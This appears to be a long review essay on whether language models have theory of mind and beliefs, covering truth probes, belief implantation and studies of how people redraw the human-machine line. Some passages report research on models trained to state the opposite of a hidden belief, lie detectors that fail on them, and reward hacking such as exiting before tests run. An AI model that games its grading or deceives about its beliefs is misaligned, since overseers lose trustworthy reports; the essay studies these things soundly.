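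1. They found a part that holds a colour. When they replaced it with the same part from a run about another colour, the model answered with that other colour.
2. This worked about as well for questions about the real cup as for questions about Anna's belief. The part therefore stores a colour without marking it as believed or real.
3. They found another part, active where the question comes, that selects between belief and reality. Copying it from a question about reality made the model answer a question about Anna with the real colour in her own story. It did not bring over the colour from the other run.

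They call the first part a "value slot" and the second a "router". The model also used the value slot when the text did not state Anna's belief and the model had to infer it from what she had seen. In those cases, changing what she had seen changed the answer 99% of the time. Prakash and colleagues had earlier traced this inference to a step in which the model looks back at the action the character observed.

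The result held in three families of models with at least 7 billion parameters. As with Othello-GPT, the interventions show that the models were using the distinction the researchers found, here between belief and reality. This is the kind of internal evidence that Hu and colleagues asked for, although it comes from a few simple sentence patterns about colours. It might also help explain the SimpleToM results. A question about Mary's next action may lead a model to select reality instead of her belief, but Steele and colleagues did not test predictions of action. They take no position on whether what they found meets philosophers' criteria for belief.

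### Is it fair to forbid a reasoning trace?

Ackerman is most interested in models that respond without a reasoning trace, because they must choose an action in a single pass through the network. If they succeed, they may have learned to track beliefs internally, without copying out the story and commenting on it.

People can think through many steps silently, without writing them out. Ackerman's human players could think and reread the rules before they acted. A model without a reasoning trace is more like a person who has to answer at a glance, and nobody would deny that a person has theory of mind because they need a moment to work out who saw what. Forbidding the trace is a good way to test what a model can do in one pass, but it is a poor criterion for theory of mind.

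Ackerman considers it possible that the trace merely gives a model more chances to hit on a memorised response. The wording of the traces is some evidence against this, since models recognised their own ignorance more often when they wrote about the player as "I" than as "you". Either way, the trace adds no facts to the story, so the model still has to make any inferences itself.

### A new capacity or a harder task?

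Recognising one's own ignorance is the best candidate for a capacity that earlier tests missed. Among models without a reasoning trace, scores on it did not correlate with scores on any other task in Ackerman's game. Children develop a similar ability only after age five, about a year after they pass the false-belief test.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) give two copies of a model a profession each and ask them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. If both players know both professions, they should pick the word loosely related to both. If only one knows the other's profession, they should pick the word that fits the less informed player's profession. If neither knows the other's, they should pick a common word unrelated to either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to 100% in the first two situations but struggled in the third unless the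 prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models did much worse, often because they treated their own knowledge as shared. False-belief tests also require a player to separate its own knowledge from another's, but here a model can't rely on a familiar plot. Rocca and colleagues derived the right words from an argument about rational players, so it would be useful to know how often people choose them.

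*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simply setting a harder task. A model has to write out the relevant beliefs of everyone in a story, including beliefs about beliefs, and then classify each one in seven ways. But a person can know where Bob will look for a ball without being able to produce such a list. The best scores were about 62% for finding the beliefs and 86% for classifying them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, after the researchers had compared its work with human lists for 21 other stories, so the scores partly measure agreement with Claude.

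Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticizes researchers for building and testing systems without defining what they were looking for. One of Cuzzolin's principles is that a machine's theory of mind should be continually updated from experience. This would exclude a model that learns nothing lasting after training, however well it acts on people's beliefs within a conversation. The requirement seems too strong, since a person who could no longer form lasting memories might still recognize that someone else has a false belief.

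### The five questions

Researchers began asking models to act on others' beliefs after the models had done well on tests based on stories, but the idea was older. Gu and colleagues take their distinction between explicit and applied theory of mind from research on children, including a 2016 study of boys with and without autism or ADHD. Riemer and colleagues point out that a 2023 paper praising GPT-4's theory of mind had already reported that the model's explanations often had little to do with how it reached its answers.

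Most of the new tests specify the right action or the best possible score, so success is easy to recognise. Riemer and colleagues mainly want to know whether an AI is ready to make decisions on its own. Low regret is a sensible requirement for that, even if a table of payoffs can meet it.

Riemer and colleagues compared models with a program, while Ackerman, Sohail and Slater tested people. Ackerman's ten players came from online groups interested in AI alignment and were probably more attentive than most people. In Sohail's much larger sample, people playing rock, paper, scissors adapted well to the simplest opponent and only partly to the next, but showed no sign of adapting correctly to the most sophisticated. Such measurements matter because a criterion that required success against all three opponents would exclude most of these people.

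The critics were right that many models fail to use what they can state. They did not foresee that a reasoning model would play well but predict badly, a result that Riemer and colleagues called puzzling.

Ackerman and Slater both accepted good results, crediting the best recent models with human-level performance on parts of their tests. Riemer and colleagues also reported the reasoning model's success, but used it mainly as further evidence that predicting and adapting are separate abilities.

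## Belief: from true statements to internal representations

Predicting where Sally will look seems different from having beliefs of one's own. Donald Davidson, a philosopher who criticised the Turing test, thought the two were connected because he held that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. He concluded that animals have no beliefs. Language models, by contrast, make fluent statements about almost everything, but it is unclear whether they believe any of them.

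### Davidson and the dog

Davidson set out his argument in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). In one of his examples, a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak tree, although the cat has actually gone up a maple. Most people would say the dog believes that the cat is in the oak. Davidson denied this, for roughly these reasons:

1. A creature that hopes for, fears or intends anything must also have beliefs.
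2. To believe something, a creature must grasp that it could be wrong. It therefore needs the concept of belief, and the idea of a truth that does not depend on what anyone believes.
3. A creature can get these concepts only by interpreting what others say.
4. A creature without language therefore has no beliefs, and no hopes, fears or intentions either.

Davidson supported the second step with an example about surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because they realise their belief was false, but a dog that finds no cat may simply start sniffing somewhere else.

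*Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) finds Davidson's defence of the second and third steps too compressed to be convincing. Young children also pose a problem for the second step. Three-year-olds who fail the Maxi test arguably lack the concept of belief, yet a three-year-old who runs to the cupboard for chocolate surely believes there is some in it. One could weaken the step to require only a sense that things may turn out differently from what one expected, but then it is no longer obvious that a creature needs language to meet the requirement.

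This argument excludes dogs but not language models, which use language and often predict correctly what a mistaken person will do. Davidson's "Turing's Test" (1990) gives a separate reason to exclude them. He argued that an interrogator who sees only typed words cannot tell whether they mean anything to the machine. What a speaker means by "dog" depends partly on which things in the world have caused the speaker to use the word. The interrogator would therefore need to see how the machine deals with objects, and the machine would need a history of causal contact with the things it talks about. Davidson's objection was that the test hides too much of what is outside the machine, not that it ignores what is inside.

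Davidson had already applied the same standard in 1987, when he imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him that walked off and talked as he did. He argued that the copy would have no thoughts, because it had never encountered the things its words seemed to be about. That conclusion is hard to accept, but it shows that he did not design the requirement to exclude machines. A robot with the right history could meet it, while a model trained only on text would have at best an indirect connection to dogs, through the people who wrote about them.

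Dennett, whose reply to Premack and Woodruff helped to inspire the false-belief test, proposed a criterion that is much easier to meet. He described an "intentional stance", in which we assume that a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to find the best move. Dennett held that if such predictions are reliable, the system really has those beliefs. He accepted that even a thermostat qualifies in a minimal way, since we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it believes the room is too cold. McCarthy wrote much the same about thermostats in 1979.

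Dennett tried to set a lower limit on what counts as a believer. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there adds nothing, because everyone can already predict that it will stay put. But anyone who knows how a thermostat works can also predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Block's look-up table would qualify as a believer too, and more easily than a thermostat. A criterion that thermostats and look-up tables meet won't settle much about language models unless it also specifies how well and how widely the predictions must work.

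### Why true statements were not enough

People usually believe what they sincerely say, but asking a model whether cats are mammals is a less reliable way to find out what it believes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that has learned to imitate people will also repeat their misconceptions. A model trained to win approval may say false things that its human raters cannot detect. Asking the same question in several ways is a better test, but a model playing a convinced flat-earther might still answer consistently.

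Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a model's view of the truth in its internal activity. They used a probe, as others did with Othello-GPT, but theirs did not need anyone to tell it which statements were true:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Record the model's internal activity for both versions. From each record, subtract the average for all the "yes" versions or all the "no" versions, so that the probe does not simply detect the word.
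3. Let the probe turn each record into a probability that the answer is true. Call these p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no".
4. Adjust the probe until the following quantity, averaged over many questions, is as small as possible:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards it for making one of the probabilities close to zero.

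Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, so the model apparently still contained the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

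The formula gives the same result if true and false change places, so the probe sorts answers into two groups without showing which is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever labelling was more accurate. They suggest that one could identify the true group without knowing the correct answers by using statements joined by "and".

### What the probes had found

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested this method and another by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes on 6,084 statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". Hardly any of the statements contained the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model and gave them negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the percentage of statements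 the probes classified correctly, with the range across three layers of the network.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

The extra training included the original statements on the same subject and negated statements on the other subject. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of the first set of results on negated statements were worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would be right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the original, so it would score less than 20%. These probes therefore seem to have responded to the "not" to some extent, but mostly to something else, perhaps how often the main words of a statement occur together.

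The method that Burns and colleagues proposed also proved unreliable with negations. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this is a problem in principle, because many properties besides truth behave consistently under negation. If most Westerners believe a statement, they generally disbelieve its negation, so a probe that tracked whether most Westerners believe a statement would satisfy the method's formula as well as one that tracked whether the statement is true.

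This is strong evidence against the probes but not against the models having beliefs, just as a thermometer that gives different readings for the same bath doesn't show that the bath has no temperature. Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that language models lack beliefs. They think training to predict text may still lead a model to track the truth, much as natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who track the truth at least some of the time.

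### The four standards

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, published the following year, the same two philosophers propose four standards for calling something inside a model belief-like (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). A better method would have to find something that meets these standards.

| Standard | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs read from the model are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Compare them with settled facts |
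| Coherence | The beliefs fit together, whatever wording expresses them | Compare results for negated, combined and reworded statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading beliefs works on every subject | Train a probe on some subjects and test it on others |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Alter the representation and see whether the text changes to match |

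Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model succeeds and because an interpreter needs a starting point. A traveller learning an unknown language, for example, assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining before trying to find out their views on monetary policy. Davidson relied on the same principle, and he also held that isolated "beliefs" that do not fit together are not beliefs.

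To check whether a model uses a representation, one might find its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards falsity. If the model then switches from an umbrella to a newspaper when choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, it was apparently using that representation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark have done something similar with simple factual statements. They also found some evidence against uniformity, because the pattern of activity that marked truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

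Herrmann and Levinstein say that all four standards come in degrees and that a model that met none of them would not be worth describing in terms of beliefs, but they give no threshold. They also admit that uniformity is partly for our convenience, since beliefs stored in many different ways would be hard for us to find. Uniformity is therefore a sensible aim for a measuring method but a questionable criterion for belief. Nobody knows whether the human brain stores beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers in the same way, and nobody would stop saying that people have beliefs if it didn't.

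They look inside models partly because they thought in 2024 that models' behaviour provided too little evidence. Models did not plan far ahead then, and it was unclear whether they had preferences. That reason is weaker now that models spend hours on tasks that require thousands of decisions.

Probes are still unreliable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false views, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested could not reliably separate the true answers from the false ones. This is a clear failure for a lie detector, but its implications for belief are less clear, because a probe that follows the character's views may be detecting something belief-like that belongs to the character.

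Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors. Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four were better at detecting lies from more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. The detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. Only the detector that used the models' reasoning traces remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the traces to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

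### Implanting a belief

Another way to study belief is to give a model a new one and see how the model behaves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, directly editing the part of the network associated with it, and training the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

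They then tested how deeply the model held the belief. To see whether the model applied it to related tasks, they asked for code for a smart oven, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get. To see whether the belief held up when challenged, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue with it over four turns. They also used probes to compare the implanted facts with facts the model had learned in its original training.

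Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompting affected the model's answers to indirect questions, but under pressure the model often stopped stating the new claim. Training on documents worked best, and the resulting models usually argued for the new claims in debate. Longer reasoning hardly changed this. One reasoning trace gave 350°F as the common advice but still ended with 450°F.

The results were weaker for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

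The internal evidence did not always match the behaviour. An ordinary truth probe generally classified the implanted facts as true whether they came from documents or from a prompt, although the model readily gave up the ones from a prompt. So a representation that a probe classifies as true is not enough for a lasting belief. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, it may have detected the style of the generated documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

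Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the "belief rate" rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

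However, a response counts towards this rate only if it acts on the fact and never mentions where the fact came from. The original model often acted on the fact but nearly always cited the prompt, so some of the improvement probably came from dropping the citation. Dropping it is a doubtful sign of belief, since a tourist who says that, according to the guidebook, the museum is closed on Mondays may well believe it.

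Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for leaving out such mentions, which they acknowledge makes the belief rate harder to trust. As a check they had not trained against, they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity while it answered. These words appeared when the original model dealt with a false fact, but hardly at all in the trained models, much as with true facts. The trained models still gave up their beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about one fact.

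In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added the requirement that an implanted belief should affect what a model learns later. They used about 56,000 documents to teach a model that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is marked, such as by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in unrelated ways, but the effect largely disappears if the training prompts describe the hacking as acceptable. If the model really believed the documents, one might expect that belief to give the same protection.

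The model passed the behavioural tests of belief that Jose and Stastny had adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including a debate. But after it learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). When documents linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, the model did adopt that style after learning to hack, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that such training can create a new association but does not easily override an old one.

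This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to control a model by changing its beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that the model did not believe what it said. As Jose and Stastny note, the documents may have strengthened the link between hacking and bad behaviour just by discussing the two together. Similarly, someone who sincerely thinks that cheating at cards is harmless might still become less honest by doing it every week.

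### How coherent people are

Coherence is the standard that people most obviously fail to meet in full. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

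Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Yet 85% of 142 students chose the longer description, a mistake now called the conjunction fallacy. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but more than half of another group made the mistake when the wording ruled out this reading. Of those asked which statement they would bet on, 56% chose the longer one.

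Nobody concludes that these students had no beliefs about Linda. If belief required perfect obedience to the laws of probability, hardly anyone would have beliefs. Psychologists usually explain such mistakes as performance failures by people who have the underlying competence. Millière and Buckner point out that the same distinction could excuse some of a language model's mistakes, although any such excuse needs independent evidence, for people as well as models.

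Incoherence can still become too great for talk of belief to be useful, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to measure how close a model comes to that point. They asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in a game is secretly the werewolf. Each case came with 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

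logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) = log[x/(1 − x)], and α and β are fixed for each prompt. In other words, the stronger the belief, the more likely the model is to say yes.

The assumption worked well for the most capable models. A belief inferred from some of a model's answers ranked its other answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The predictions also carried over to areas and kinds of prompt that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit α and β. This makes Dennett's criterion more demanding, since a single number can also predict a thermostat, but only for one kind of decision.

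Some of the prompts posed the same problem in different words. One told the model to act if the probability was above a third. Another offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. The bet is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) > 0, or when p is above a third. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, while the strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra, treated the versions almost alike. Tversky and Kahneman's students also answered differently when the question became a bet, though betting made them more coherent.

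Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs about a case often form while it reasons. When they had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models gave depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. It may therefore be wrong to ask what "the model" believes about a difficult case before it has done any reasoning, just as it may be wrong to ask what a doctor believes before reading the patient's notes.

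A fair standard of coherence would be one that ordinary people meet. They rarely accept both a plain statement and its plain negation, or change their minds because someone says "the dog is to the left of the cup" instead of "the cup is to the right of the dog". They act on their beliefs in many situations, and they can usually repair a contradiction once they see it. It is reasonable to expect all of this from a model, but not probabilities that never conflict or answers that no rewording can change.

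### Refinement or retreat

What people say, how consistently they say it and how they act usually go together, so there was little need to decide which mattered most for belief. In language models these can diverge. A model can state a truth merely by imitation, or represent the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. Researchers moved from testing for true statements to testing for consistent answers, and then to looking for internal representations. This was mostly a refinement of a vague concept, because at each stage they could show how a system might pass the old test without believing anything. Models can also meet the newer standards, at least to some degree.

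Some of the additions do look more like moving the goalposts. Nobody has required uniformity of people, and a standard without a threshold lets anyone who dislikes a result ask for more. But Smolin and Wilder went back to behaviour and concluded that "belief" is a useful description of the most capable models. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. That sceptic would need a further criterion, such as consciousness or Davidson's causal history, and a reason for it.

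### The five questions

Davidson's requirements of coherence and a causal history predate modern language models. The objection about negation came after the first truth probes had succeeded, but it was a criticism of a way of measuring beliefs, not of the models.

Slocum and colleagues give the most definite tests, because they check whether a model keeps using an implanted fact in new tasks and when challenged. Herrmann and Levinstein say what kind of evidence would count but leave open how much is enough. Davidson likewise says what kind of contact with the world would count, but not how much of it is needed.

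The Linda experiment shows how well people meet one part of the coherence standard. Smolin and Wilder did not give their 16 prompts to people, and Slocum and colleagues did not try to implant the same false facts in people. Either comparison would help, particularly because people also pick up false beliefs from what they read.

Levinstein and Herrmann predicted that probes would keep tracking properties that merely correlate with truth, and the failures that von Klinski, Cooney and their colleagues found in 2026 fit that prediction. The suspicion that models have no stable view behind their different answers has held up less well, because it describes weak models fairly well but the most capable ones badly.

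Slocum and colleagues accepted that plausible implanted facts often behave like genuine knowledge. Jose and Stastny's model passed similar behavioural tests, but they called its beliefs shallow because of what happened in later training. They had a practical reason for adding this test, but they have not shown that human beliefs would pass it.

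## Experiments on how people redraw the line between humans and machines

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, put "holding beliefs" on a list of ten traits they thought distinguish people from AI. They wanted to know whether people change their ideas about what makes someone human when they hear that machines are catching up. Such a change would suggest a motive for moving the goalposts, though it wouldn't show that any particular critic had acted on it.

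### Reading about AI or about trees

Santoro and Monin got the idea for their experiments from AlphaGo's victories at Go. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, reports that they thought people sounded defensive when discussing the news, and that the talk drifted towards what AI still couldn't do. One explanation comes from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with others, so a group that starts to resemble theirs may prompt them to look for new differences.

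Santoro and Monin (2023) reported five studies with 5,111 participants in *The AI Effect*. The main experiment built on a survey:

1. They listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. They expected people to see the other ten as distinctively human, including having a personality, being moral, feeling love and holding beliefs.
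2. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.
3. About 800 people then read an article. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees.
4. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human.

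Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than participants who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that the AI group would rate the shared attributes as less essential, but it didn't.

Santoro and Monin called their result the AI effect, but it is only half of what Pamela McCorduck described. The critics she wrote about stopped counting checkers as thinking once a machine could play it, whereas Santoro and Monin's participants valued logic and language as much as before and gave more weight to other things.

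Santoro and Monin tested two other explanations. One was that people react this way whenever they think of something non-human in human terms. The other was that participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. After testing both, they still concluded that learning about AI produces the effect. In the last study, merely mentioning AI's advances was enough to produce it.

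The effect could still be small, because an experiment with about 400 people in each group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The two lists also differ in more than what AI can do. Most of the shared attributes concern thinking and perceiving, while most of the distinctive ones concern feelings, values and relationships. Reading about machines may remind people of the importance of feelings whether or not they want to protect human uniqueness. A stricter test would tell some people that AI has a particular attribute and others that AI lacks it.

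In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They leave open whether people who now use such models every day still feel threatened.

### A result in the opposite direction

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to the stricter test with three experiments on 920 people in China. They distinguished agency, the capacity to think and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities, such as planning and communication, from 1 (more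 essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

The second experiment dropped the control group and added ratings of experience. In the third, everyone read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency. The other half read that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different.

| Experiment | What participants read | Agency | Experience |
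|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots have high agency | 4.65 | – |
| 1 | Nothing | 5.01 | – |
| 1 | Robots have low agency | 5.20 | – |
| 2 | Robots have high agency | 4.85 | 6.12 |
| 2 | Robots have low agency | 5.27 | 6.19 |
| 3 | Robots' agency is like ours | 4.63 | 6.21 |
| 3 | Robots' agency is not like ours | 4.84 | 6.16 |

Here people gave less weight to the trait that machines seemed to be acquiring and no more weight to the alternative, which looks much more like McCorduck's complaint. In the first experiment, the group that read about high agency differed from the control group by 0.46 standard deviations and from the low-agency group by 0.59.

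The rating scale makes that conclusion doubtful, though. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, whereas Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT plans well may rate planning closer to the robot end of the scale because it now seems important for robots, even if they think it is just as important for humans as before.

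Xu and colleagues explain the conflict differently. They suggest that earlier studies used abilities that had long seemed machine-like, such as computation and detecting sounds, so people already gave them low ratings. That may be part of the explanation, but Santoro and Monin's shared list also included communicating, which Xu and colleagues used too. Xu and colleagues also point out that both their groups read about robots, which may have kept ratings of experience high in both. Those ratings were above 6 out of 7, so they had little room to rise.

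Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to a feeling that the boundary between humans and machines is blurring. People who read about high agency reported more of this feeling (5.10 versus 4.09 on a seven-point scale). But in the statistical analysis, this feeling accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.42-point difference in agency ratings, about a fifth. When the third experiment manipulated the feeling directly, the ratings changed by only 0.21 points. Wanting to stay distinctive may therefore be one cause of the shift, but not the main one.

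### The same picture with a different label

Kobe Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, tested something closer to a double standard. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI rather than by a person. They also saw it as less creative and felt less awe. The difference was larger among people who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative.

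The quality of the artwork can't explain the difference, because only the label changed. Shannon predicted that chess-playing machines might lead people to restrict their concept of thinking, and people seem to do something similar here with creativity. Still, the label gives people information. Someone who values a painting partly for what the painter was trying to express has a reason to value it less if nobody was trying to express anything. It is harder to see how that would justify judging the picture less inventive.

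### When people let machines across the line

In other experiments, people who learned about AI became more willing to credit it with human qualities. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned participants before and after they read a language model's answers. After reading them, participants rated their own agency and experience more highly but considered both less unique to humans. In a summary, the psychologist who writes as pilyoung reports that the 133 participants read ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and suggests that people protect their view of themselves while becoming less sure about humanity in general.

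This does not strictly contradict Santoro and Monin, because an attribute can be essential to being human without being unique to humans. But it is not what one would expect if people were trying to keep humans distinct from machines. The change in experience, which came to seem less unique to humans, is especially odd because good answers to hard questions are little evidence of feeling. An early version of the research was titled *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), which suggests an ELIZA effect more than an AI effect. Some of the change might come from participants answering the same questions twice, a problem Santoro and Monin avoided by comparing separate groups.

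Believing that AI is more intelligent can also lead people to see it as more moral, although Santoro and Monin counted morality as distinctively human. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, had 331 people in the UK read one of two expert forecasts. One predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence, and the other dismissed chatbots as "just repeating words back to us without really understanding". On a seven-point scale, readers of the first forecast expected AI to be more intelligent (6.13 against 4.21) and more moral (3.20 against 2.57, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations). In another study, 374 people read about a fictional AI whose work on vaccines had either impressed or disappointed experts. Those who read that it had impressed experts rated it 0.63 standard deviations more moral.

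In both studies, people still expected the AI to be less moral than the average human, so they seem to have moved it closer to the line between humans and machines but not across it. The forecasts had a much larger effect on expected intelligence, 1.47 standard deviations, so experts may strongly influence lay people's views. With no neutral forecast for comparison, it is unclear whether the praise or the dismissal had more influence.

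People may also lower their view of humans towards their view of machines. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, seeing humanlike social and emotional abilities in a machine leads people to judge actual humans as less human. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* explains that people group the two together and, because they still think AI has less of a mind, their opinion of humans falls. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes a study in which people who had seen robots do things like dance were more likely to support giving workers shakes instead of meals or housing them in capsule dormitories. When the robots had extreme abilities unlike anything human, people instead saw other people as more human.

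Social identity theory would suggest roughly the opposite, that people insist on their differences from a machine more when it resembles them. The experiments measured different things, so both accounts could be right about some situations, but neither supports a general rule that people defend human uniqueness whenever a machine improves.

*LLMorphism* (2026) names a related belief, that human thought works like a language model. Someone who holds it might say that people also just predict the next word, or that human reasoning aims at plausibility rather than truth. The paper calls this belief a bias because similar output does not establish a similar process, as Block also argued about machines. It proposes exposing people to language models and measuring whether they then describe human thought in these terms. That experiment would be useful because most research on redrawing the line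 measures changes in what people demand of machines, and would miss people who had lowered their opinion of humans instead.

### From the public to researchers

Lay people's views of machine minds also depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities. On average, they placed the agency of AIs between that of inanimate objects and ants, and they thought ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. In Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants and animals. Stone also varied whether a news story described language models in human or computational terms, but this made no difference. In *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, however, short videos presenting the models as companions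 led people to attribute more mental capacities to them.

None of these experiments measured the standards that researchers apply to machine belief or understanding. A person can consistently believe that love is essential to being human and that a machine incapable of love understands how a chess bishop moves. No experimenter asked participants to state a criterion, showed them a machine that met it and checked whether they changed it. The participants therefore cannot have moved the goalposts in the strict sense, even if their priorities changed.

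Researchers may have the same feelings about human uniqueness as anyone else, but they know more about how the systems work and have to give reasons that others can check. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that ordinary users' beliefs about the models' mental states often differ from expert opinion. It would therefore be risky to use the way members of the public responded to reading about AI instead of trees to explain Ullman's altered stories or the objections to Winograd schemas.

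### A direct test of researchers' criteria

A better study would ask researchers to commit themselves before they know the results. It could use a test that current models fail and a capacity that the test is supposed to measure, such as theory of mind. Before anyone runs the next generation of models, each researcher would estimate three probabilities:

- p, the probability that the next model will have the capacity;
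- a, the probability that it will pass if it has the capacity;
- b, the probability that it will pass if it lacks the capacity.

If the model passes, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the researcher should now assign to its having the capacity:

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

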